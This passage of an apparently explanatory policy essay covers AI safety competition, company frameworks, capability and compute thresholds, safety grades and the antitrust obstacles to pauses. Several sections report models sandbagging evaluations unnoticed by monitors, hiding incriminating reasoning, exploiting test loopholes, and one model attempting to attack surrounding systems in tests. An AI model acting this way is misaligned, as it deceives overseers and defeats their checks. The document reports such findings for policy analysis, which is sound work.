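- **Shared upside**: everyone gains a lot if all are careful, which raises the 3.
- **Low exposure**: a company loses little if it is careful and its rival is not, which raises the 1.
- **Low advantage**: a company gains little by cutting corners while its rival is careful, which lowers the 4.
- **Shared downside**: everyone loses heavily if all cut corners, which lowers the 2.

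Trust alone cannot solve the problem, because with the numbers in the table a company does better by cutting corners even if it is certain that its rival will be careful. But suppose a regulator fines companies that cut corners, or customers leave them, so that the payoff for cutting corners against a careful rival falls from 4 to 2.5. If p is the probability that the rival is careful, being careful is now worth 3p + 1(1 − p) on average, and cutting corners is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p). Being careful is the better choice once p is above two-thirds. Outside inspection could then change a company's choice by raising its confidence in its rival from, say, 50% to 80%.

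Askell and colleagues recommended correcting misconceptions about AI development, collaborating on shared research problems, opening development to more oversight, and rewarding companies that keep to safety standards. They also thought that ordinary market incentives would be weaker in AI than in most industries. This matters to the argument between Cary and Winter because investors can learn about Delaware law and pay less for shares, but customers can hardly judge how safe a frontier model is. People other than customers are also at risk. Askell and colleagues gave the example of a car with faulty brakes, which can injure a pedestrian. A company that loses no sales when it harms outsiders will spend too little on protecting them.

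They acknowledged that their argument assumes being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Companies that arrive later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and in many industries they do better. If that is true of AI, companies gain less from speed and have less reason to cut corners. They also pointed out that AI development may have no end point, in which case companies would still have a reason to hurry to stay ahead.

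### The race to the top

Amodei has argued since before Guterres's warning that competition can also raise safety standards. His fullest account, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, describes how this works in hiring. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he wrote, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He compared the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, while accepting that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

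This is Winter's argument with engineers in place of investors. It has a similar strength, because a researcher choosing between job offers can judge a company's safety practices far better than a customer can. But it applies only to practices that researchers notice and care about, and only while companies are short of researchers. Amodei also admitted that the method works best for a leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. So a company that wants to set an example has a reason to compete harder.

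Anthropic's safety framework is the best test of the idea. The company published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. By Anthropic's own assessment (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Some companies also copied its filters that block help with biological weapons, and California, New York and the EU began requiring frontier developers to publish frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, likewise credits such frameworks with serving as a foundation for those laws. Governments were also pressing for frameworks, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul companies pledged to write them, so Anthropic's example was probably one cause among several.

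In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but doubted that a company could be trusted to counteract them. Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to go public. Karpf thought Amodei's concern was genuine but came second to his commercial ambitions, and that Anthropic would revise its proposals whenever they got in its way. The company had revised its best-known promise seven months earlier.

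### Falling standards, and standards that rise too slowly

Suppose a company spends four weeks testing a model, then only three weeks testing a stronger one the next year because a rival is about to release its own. The company's standard has fallen. If it spends five weeks on the stronger model instead, its standard has risen, but the public is less well protected than before if that model needed ten. A rival may be to blame in both cases, but only the first is literally a race to the bottom.

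A fixed minimum, like the one Cary wanted from Congress, stops standards from falling but does little when they rise too slowly. In that case, the minimum has to rise with capability, or capability has to grow more slowly. Guterres's argument depends only on the weaker claim that competition keeps standards below what the risks require.

To tell the cases apart, a researcher would compare the same safeguards across successive models: how long outsiders had to test each model, what share of staff and computing power went to safety, and which attacks the company promised to withstand. The researcher would also check whether a change followed a rival's move. Promises would have to be tracked separately from practice, because a company can weaken a promise without changing what it does. Companies disclose far more about their promises than about their testing schedules or budgets.

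### What companies have weakened

The clearest case is Anthropic's promise to pause. PC Gamer quoted the original wording, under which the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not meet its own safety requirements. The promise did not depend on what other companies did. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it in version 3.0 of the policy, which separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations if its rivals don't.

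Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the reason, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME, in a remark Semafor quoted, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Brandeis had described similar reasoning by states that still believed in a limit but gave up on enforcing it alone.

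Anthropic also states in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up its promise partly because it expected rivals to undercut it, before any had forced it to choose. It also wrote that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger level, that the federal government had shown little interest in safety rules, and that some protections in the old policy might be impossible for any company to provide alone. On that last point, it cited a RAND report's finding that security against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible.

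Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and that some decided no company's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Unlike a promise, that freedom does not oblige it to pause when pausing is expensive. In exchange, the new policy requires Anthropic to report publicly on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

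In May 2025, Anthropic made a smaller change, narrowing its next level of security just before putting it into effect that month. It amended a footnote so that this level no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as an employee determined to steal a model. The footnote had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic explained that the dangers in question were more likely to come from users who got past its filters than from theft. That may be right, but the change is still evidence of a falling standard. It is only weak evidence of a race, because Anthropic did not cite competition.

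The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements depending on how competitors behave. One of the index's reviewers objected that under such terms a company doesn't have to apply its rules strictly if others don't, and the institute concluded that this encourages a race to the bottom.

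A clause that refers to competitors can also push standards up. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised that if all its rivals at the frontier could show that they had catastrophic risks under control, it would match them and delay development until it had done so. It also promised to delay if it had a clear lead and could not show that its own model was safe, for as long as it kept the lead. This is close to the result in *Racing to the precipice* that a team far enough ahead can take full safety precautions and still win. But both promises apply only when Anthropic has strong evidence about its rivals, and it expects that it often won't have enough. If every company waits for proof that the others are careful, none is obliged to raise its own standards.

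People inside and outside the companies have accused them of racing. According to Fortune (2026), Coxon, the researcher who resigned before Guterres's remarks and had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that each company cared more about beating the other and its global competitors than about safety. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges".

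*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement came out the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, raising more than $81 billion, and that it had over 1,000 signers by 24 November. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Nate Soares, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute has long warned of human extinction. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Guillaume Verdon, who as "Beff Jezos" promotes a movement to speed up AI, also signed.

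People with such different views can agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its reputation without agreeing on what it should do instead. Some of them also run or work for other AI companies. The statement adds little evidence about standards beyond the policy change it criticises. "Quietly" is an unfair description of the February 2026 change, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. It better describes the May 2025 footnote.

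### What companies have kept or strengthened

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot gave up some performance for safety. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). A company in a pure race to the bottom would not do this, because the same knowledge helps customers find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

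But the previous Kimi model had scored 33%. Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. Although it raised its safety standard, the model it released was still far better at hacking, and so more dangerous, than the one it replaced.

Anthropic has also accepted commercial setbacks. The Future of Life Institute recorded that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and surveillance within the United States. Since then, Anthropic has gone beyond what version 3.0 requires by letting outside evaluators work inside the company and delaying the training of its next model. However, the institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military work between 2024 and 2026.

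Published frameworks are a more lasting gain. Five of the nine companies in the index have one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Where the law now requires a framework, a company can't abandon it because a rival has none, but it can still weaken the promises in it, as happened in 2026. The reviewers found that the frameworks rarely state in numbers what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can also overrule its safety advisers.

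### The latest safety grades

The same index, published in July 2026, grades each company. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and protection for whistleblowers. They used public documents, news reports and a questionnaire that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, judging each company against fixed descriptions of good and bad practice rather than against the other companies. The institute averaged the grades in each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

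| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

Of the eight companies in both editions, four fell, three stayed the same and Meta rose. Companies did worst in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. None scored above a D+. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, signed the statement against Anthropic, although the institute's index ranks Anthropic first. The two positions are consistent, because Anthropic's C+ is a poor grade even though it is the highest any company received.

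Some of the falls are small or partly due to changes in the index. OpenAI missed another C+ by two hundredths of a point. The institute added indicators on military use and harmful incidents, and one expert joined the panel. Companies also decide what to disclose, so a secretive company may score worse than its practices deserve. The institute also has a stake in some indicators, such as whether a company answered its questionnaire and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence that the institute organised.

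Over a longer period, the leading companies have improved. In the 2024 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic got a C, OpenAI and Google got D+ or lower, and Meta failed, according to figures from the magazine IEEE Spectrum in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The companies' safety practices were therefore probably better in mid-2026 than two years earlier, though their promises to pause were weaker. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) described a "widening gap between capability and safety". Both findings are more consistent with safety standards rising too slowly than with a general collapse.

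The index is also an attempt to start a race to the top. The Future of Life Institute hopes that making safety practices easy to compare will put companies' reputations at stake and so offset the pressure to put profit first. The comparisons would give customers and recruits some of the information that Askell and colleagues thought these groups lacked. So far the grades have not stopped the leading companies from weakening their pledges to pause. Only Meta's grade rose, because it published a fuller framework and tested its models more. Its chief executive nevertheless rejected the calls for a slowdown two months after the index came out.

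## When a more powerful AI system needs stronger safeguards

Guterres asked for a shared understanding of when more powerful AI systems need stronger safeguards. To agree on that, countries would need a way to measure how powerful or dangerous a system is, a threshold, and a consequence for any system that reaches it. Drink-driving laws have all three, since police measure the alcohol in a driver's blood, the law sets a limit, and drivers who exceed it can lose their licence. Guterres did not propose a measure, threshold or consequence for AI in the remarks that Xinhua reported.

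Companies and lawmakers have written thresholds of their own since 2023, and researchers have proposed others. They use four main measures.

| Measure | Who uses it | What crossing the line triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The EU, California and New York | Legal duties to assess, reduce or disclose risks |
| Tested capability | Frontier AI companies | Stronger security and misuse protection, or a halt |
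| Estimated risk | Mostly proposals so far | Limits on development until the estimate falls |
| Speed of AI-driven AI research | OpenAI and Anthropic | Stronger security, extra risk analysis or a halt |

### Training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10²⁵. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold does.

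California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure, and Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026.

A common approximation gives the compute for a training run:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. For each parameter and each token, the computer performs about two operations to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct it, which gives the 6. A model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10¹¹) and 20 trillion training tokens (2 × 10¹³) therefore needs

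6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is nearly five times the EU's threshold and just under half of California's, so the same model would be presumed risky under EU rules but fall outside California's frontier rules.

Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer knows it before training starts and an inspector can check it against chips and electricity bills. But it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, after three halvings, or about two years, a developer could match the model in the example with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, or let a finished model spend longer on each problem, and neither adds much to the model's training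 compute.

The fixed threshold also covers more models as computers get cheaper. Only a handful of companies had trained a model above 10²⁵ operations when the EU agreed on that threshold, but by mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 such models.

These laws use compute to determine which companies they cover, but they let developers make most of the decisions about which abilities are dangerous. OpenAI (2026) published a document in May that explains how its practices match California's law and the EU's code of practice, but it still uses its own internal framework to define and manage the most serious risks.

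In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed giving outsiders some of that decision. A qualified third party would test any model above a compute threshold, for which he gave no figure. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a release if the results showed unacceptable risks. Compute would serve as a simple filter for choosing which models to test, so it matters less if compute is a poor measure of danger.

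### Tested capability

A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each danger. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It reaches Critical if it opens up a new kind of route. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well.

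OpenAI applied the Critical level for the first time in August and September 2026, to the cyberattack abilities of a model called Astra.

1. The framework defines the line. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when a person gives it only a broad goal.
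2. On 6 August, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced stricter security, monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent, and a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.
3. OpenAI kept testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra far outperformed the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.
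4. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared the model Critical.
5. OpenAI tested its safeguards against malicious users and against Astra acting without permission. Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in a set of attempts to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.
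6. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and released Astra on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities.

The threshold changed what OpenAI did, but it is hard to say how much, because the Hugging Face incident had just given the company another reason to be careful. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run for longer. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitored.

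It is less clear that the threshold limited OpenAI. Under the framework, the company must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only some of Astra's development, then declared the model Critical and the safeguards adequate in the same post. It released Astra 27 days after first warning that the model might be Critical.

OpenAI's framework doesn't state what failure rate would be too high for safeguards to count as "enough". In the test, about one prohibited request in twelve got past Astra's own refusals, although OpenAI has further filters behind them. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected in 2025 that the sections on safeguards rarely mention how sure the company must be that they work, and so are not much of a commitment. The Michael Dukakis Institute credited OpenAI with disclosing unusually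 well, including facts against its own interest, but objected that OpenAI created the scale, set the "Critical" threshold and made the assessment itself. Outsiders can't tell what "Critical" corresponds to at another company.

OpenAI and Anthropic set similar first thresholds for biological weapons but different higher ones. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can meaningfully help someone with only a basic technical background make a known threat. The first threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy was almost the same. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the laboratory work without people. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. A model that helped such a programme produce a known agent in bulk could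 reach this threshold without reaching OpenAI's Critical one.

### Estimated risk

Compute and capability matter because they indicate risk, so a regulator could try to limit the risk directly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers this ideal in principle. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule requiring each company to keep the existential risk it creates below 1% per month, as judged by independent assessors.

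If the risk of catastrophe stayed at 1% every month, the chance of one over a year would be 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%.

Under a risk limit, a company would benefit from anything that made its system safer. It could choose a safer but less efficient design, whereas a compute threshold would count the extra operations against it. It could also advance faster when it had strong evidence of safety.

The rule's weakness is its reliance on a risk estimate. Aviation regulators can require catastrophic failures to be extremely rare because engineers have decades of data on how parts wear out and how aircraft crash. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, so one competent assessor might put the monthly risk at 0.1% and another at 3%, with no record of past cases to settle the disagreement. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that risk assessment is subjective and that this makes the rule more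 vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

### The speed of AI research

A model that speeds up AI research shortens the time available to prepare for later models, even if it is not dangerous itself. OpenAI counts a model as Critical for self-improvement if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic sets a lower threshold, which is double the 2018 to 2024 pace, or two years of progress in one.

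A company whose AI tripled the pace of progress would therefore be past Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's, even allowing for the different base years. If Davidson is right that AI labour has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, then Anthropic is already close to its own threshold, while the same speed-up at OpenAI would not count as Critical by that test.

Even the word "doubling" was ambiguous until Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant twice the progress in AI capabilities overall, not twice the productivity of its researchers. The two can differ widely when researchers are short of computing power for experiments.

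Anthropic has also had trouble applying a simpler threshold, which its earlier policy set for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, even though the policy required one only for models that had crossed the threshold.

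Lifland and colleagues suggest letting companies use a model for AI research only after a set time, perhaps nine months, has passed since it finished training. Inspectors would then check a date, which is much easier than measuring a rate of progress, but they would still have to distinguish AI research from ordinary programming. Amodei also included "speed limits" on self-improvement in the principles for legislation he proposed in November.

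### The promise made in Seoul

Governments and companies had already promised to agree on thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to define the threshold at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and to explain how it would tell when a model had reached that threshold. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below the threshold. The companies were to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

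At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU said they would work on shared risk thresholds and aim to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. The United States joined that commitment, but China did not. The Paris summit ended without shared thresholds, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign its final statement.

The companies did better than the governments. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by more than 100 experts that Bengio chaired. But Mistral and Z.ai, which had both signed in Seoul, had still not published one when the Future of Life Institute graded them in July 2026, and several companies that did have since weakened theirs. The commitments produced documents that outsiders can read and criticise, but had no enforcement and let each company choose its own measure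 and level, so there is no common threshold for stronger safeguards.

### What tests can miss

Most of these thresholds depend on what a model can do, but a test shows only what it did on that occasion. A model may fail because the testers prompted it poorly. Developers use the term "elicitation" for getting a model's best performance. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing and found that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, including letting the model reason in writing and taking the best of several attempts.

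The second omission can matter a lot. Suppose a model succeeds at a step in an attack 5% of the time, and its attempts are independent. A tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰).

One remedy is to act before a model reaches the danger level. Anthropic's first policy called for tests that would give warning before a model reached that level through a sixfold increase in scale. The company later found that its methods could not confidently predict capabilities that far ahead, and relied on rough judgement.

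A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reported that when testers pushed the model to underperform on evaluations, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. Astra was also better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. Testers had asked for most of this behaviour, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol in OpenAI's other tests, so the finding isn't evidence that Astra hid abilities from OpenAI. But it does make a low score from a model like Astra weaker evidence of safety than one from an older model that could not have hidden anything.

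Like the Scientific Panel, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. It also found that they exploit loopholes in tests, and that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model will perform in use. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected until after release.

Tests also become outdated, as ExploitBench did when Astra got every question right, and so do thresholds. Anthropic revised its policy three times between April and May 2026, and the last revision changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A treaty that needed the consent of 193 states for each revision would fall behind quickly.

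### Thresholds that states keep secret

Countries cannot agree on a threshold that they are not allowed to see, however precise it is. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to a frontier model for 30 days before releasing it. The Next Web reported that its benchmarks and thresholds are classified, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

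Governments have reasons to keep their tests secret. Rivals could learn from a published cyber test which attacks the United States worries about and perhaps which it can carry out, and companies could train their models to pass it. China has the same reasons to hide its own tests. But neither country can adopt a threshold that the other keeps secret, or confirm that the other is applying it.

A columnist at Semafor agreed that secrecy doesn't inspire confidence, since regulators don't use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars. But he thought it more likely that "there isn't a ball to hide yet", because the government was still working out how to evaluate these models. If so, ignorance is as much an obstacle to a shared threshold as rivalry is, and ignorance is easier to overcome.

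### Acting on rough thresholds

Even though tests are imprecise, it makes sense to strengthen safeguards once tests can no longer rule out a danger, without waiting for proof, because acting too late can cost far more than acting too early. Suppose stronger safeguards for a model cost $1 billion in delay and lost sales, and would prevent an attack that does $200 billion of damage, at the low end of what OpenAI calls severe harm. The safeguards are worth having if the chance of that attack without them is above 1/200, or 0.5%, and no current test can show that a risk is that low.

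Companies have sometimes strengthened safeguards before they were sure a model needed them. OpenAI tightened security around Astra more than three weeks before it was sure that the model was Critical. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards against biological weapons to Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model needed them.

The calculation leaves out who bears each cost. The company bears the $1 billion, while most of the $200 billion falls on outsiders, like the pedestrian in the faulty-brakes example. This is a reason to put the trigger in law or in an agreement among rivals.

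Rough thresholds have drawbacks, and they can target the wrong risks. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including efforts to defend computer systems. Amodei argued that rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have burdened companies while missing the main sources of risk, because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take. By 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, citing the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find security flaws.

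His objection is a good argument against fixing detailed safeguards in a treaty. It is much weaker against an agreement that uses compute to decide which models need testing, has outsiders test them, requires stronger protection when a named danger cannot be ruled out, and sets a date for revising its thresholds.

Guterres came closer to proposing such an agreement on 24 November, when he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and the safeguards needed for those risks. Xinhua's report of the speech gives no figures for any of these. The common methods would provide the measure of risk that was missing in September, and the baselines could set the level at which safeguards would apply.

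OpenAI made a similar proposal at about the same time. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants developers to agree on a series of thresholds and to show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before going further. It would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Like Guterres, OpenAI did not specify the levels. It wants the first check to assess how well people can monitor a model, and OpenAI says Astra was harder to monitor than the model before it.

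## Why Guterres said isolated and unverifiable pauses would not work

Thresholds only help if companies slow down or stop when they reach one, and Guterres did not think companies could do this well enough alone. Xinhua reported that he warned against relying on voluntary pauses that are isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied.

A pause halts some part of AI development, while pacing slows it down. Pacing can include a pause, and the first option Lifland and colleagues propose is to stop improving frontier models until better rules are ready. Amodei wants pacing without a general pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable" in his November essay.

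A pause is easier to check than an agreed pace of development, because an inspector only has to find out whether a company is still training, rather than measure how fast capabilities are growing. But either one can fail if it is isolated or unverifiable, the defects Guterres named.

### How each defect defeats a pause

A pause is isolated if other developers near the frontier carry on. Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B and stops for six months. B catches up after three months and keeps going, so A delays the frontier by three months at most and is three months behind when it resumes. A longer pause wouldn't help, because the delay can't exceed A's lead. To avoid this problem, every developer close to the frontier would have to join. A company two years behind could stay out of a six-month pause without undermining it.

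If nobody can verify a pause, a company can announce that it has stopped training and continue in secret. Even if nobody cheats, a company that thinks a rival may still be training has a reason to resume, and the rival has little reason to pause if it expects that. Letting outsiders check whether companies have stopped would address both problems.

A pause is unevenly applied if the same promise restricts some companies much more than others. Suppose all companies agree not to start pretraining a model in December or January. A company that finished pretraining in November loses very little, because it can spend both months improving its new model with reinforcement learning, while a company that planned to start on 1 December loses two months. A pause could also be uneven if companies defined "frontier model" differently, or if one government enforced the rules more strictly than another.

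Companies would need a common set of rules for a pause to work. According to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Anthropic has written that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Companies could find even identical rules hard to agree on, because a pause preserves the leader's advantage and those that are behind may see it as a way to keep them there.

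In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Musk, who launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year. No lab paused, and Felstead's explanation is that none could be confident the others would follow. The letter shows how little a public appeal achieves, but not what happens when one company does stop.

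### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps, which between them address all three defects.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives independent assessors continuing, employee-like access. They check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. This addresses the problem of verification, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for anyone else.
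2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it. This would make a slowdown less isolated, and common standards would make it more even.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. This deals with the isolation that remains if American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not.

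Amodei wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in this order, but one reason to start with evaluators is that a company can admit them alone and a later agreement would need them. However, evaluators at Anthropic can't tell Anthropic what OpenAI is doing, so a joint slowdown becomes verifiable only once rivals admit evaluators too. Guterres wanted to start instead with the leading countries opening channels to one another.

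People disagree about how much depends on the third step. The AI Futures Project argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If so, even a slowdown by every American company would be too isolated. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and the United States might manage that much delay with less help from China.

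### The law against agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. Felstead argued that a court could put a joint pause in this category, because rivals would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

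He applied this to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend, although one company's failed test still restricts its rivals. A formal agreement among the companies carries the most legal risk.

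Firm commitments, a duty to notify rivals, verification and penalties would make a pause work, but they would also prove to a court that an agreement exists. Under American law, the isolated pause that Guterres criticised is therefore the safest kind for a company to attempt.

Safety may not be a sufficient defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would lead to worse and more dangerous work. Felstead thought a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never dealt with the companies. But a company would risk years of litigation to find out.

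According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest American labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers filed the first lawsuit, against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that their complaint relied almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite this sequence as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

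The plaintiffs complain that a joint slowdown makes paid subscriptions less valuable, but they do not object to a company slowing down by itself, as Huamani (2026) noted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They still have to prove an agreement, since several executives can praise the same proposal without promising one another anything. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to advise against the more specific talks that a pause with common rules would need.

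Felstead suggested that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue new guidelines on how they would treat a safety pause. A statute requiring developers to stop at a given threshold would be a more complete solution, because companies obeying a law would not be conspiring. He opposed a general exemption for AI companies. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) went further and dismissed the industry's request for an exemption as a ruse. That suspicion has some basis, because rivals legally allowed to discuss how fast to improve their products could use those talks to avoid competing.

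### Evaluators inside the companies

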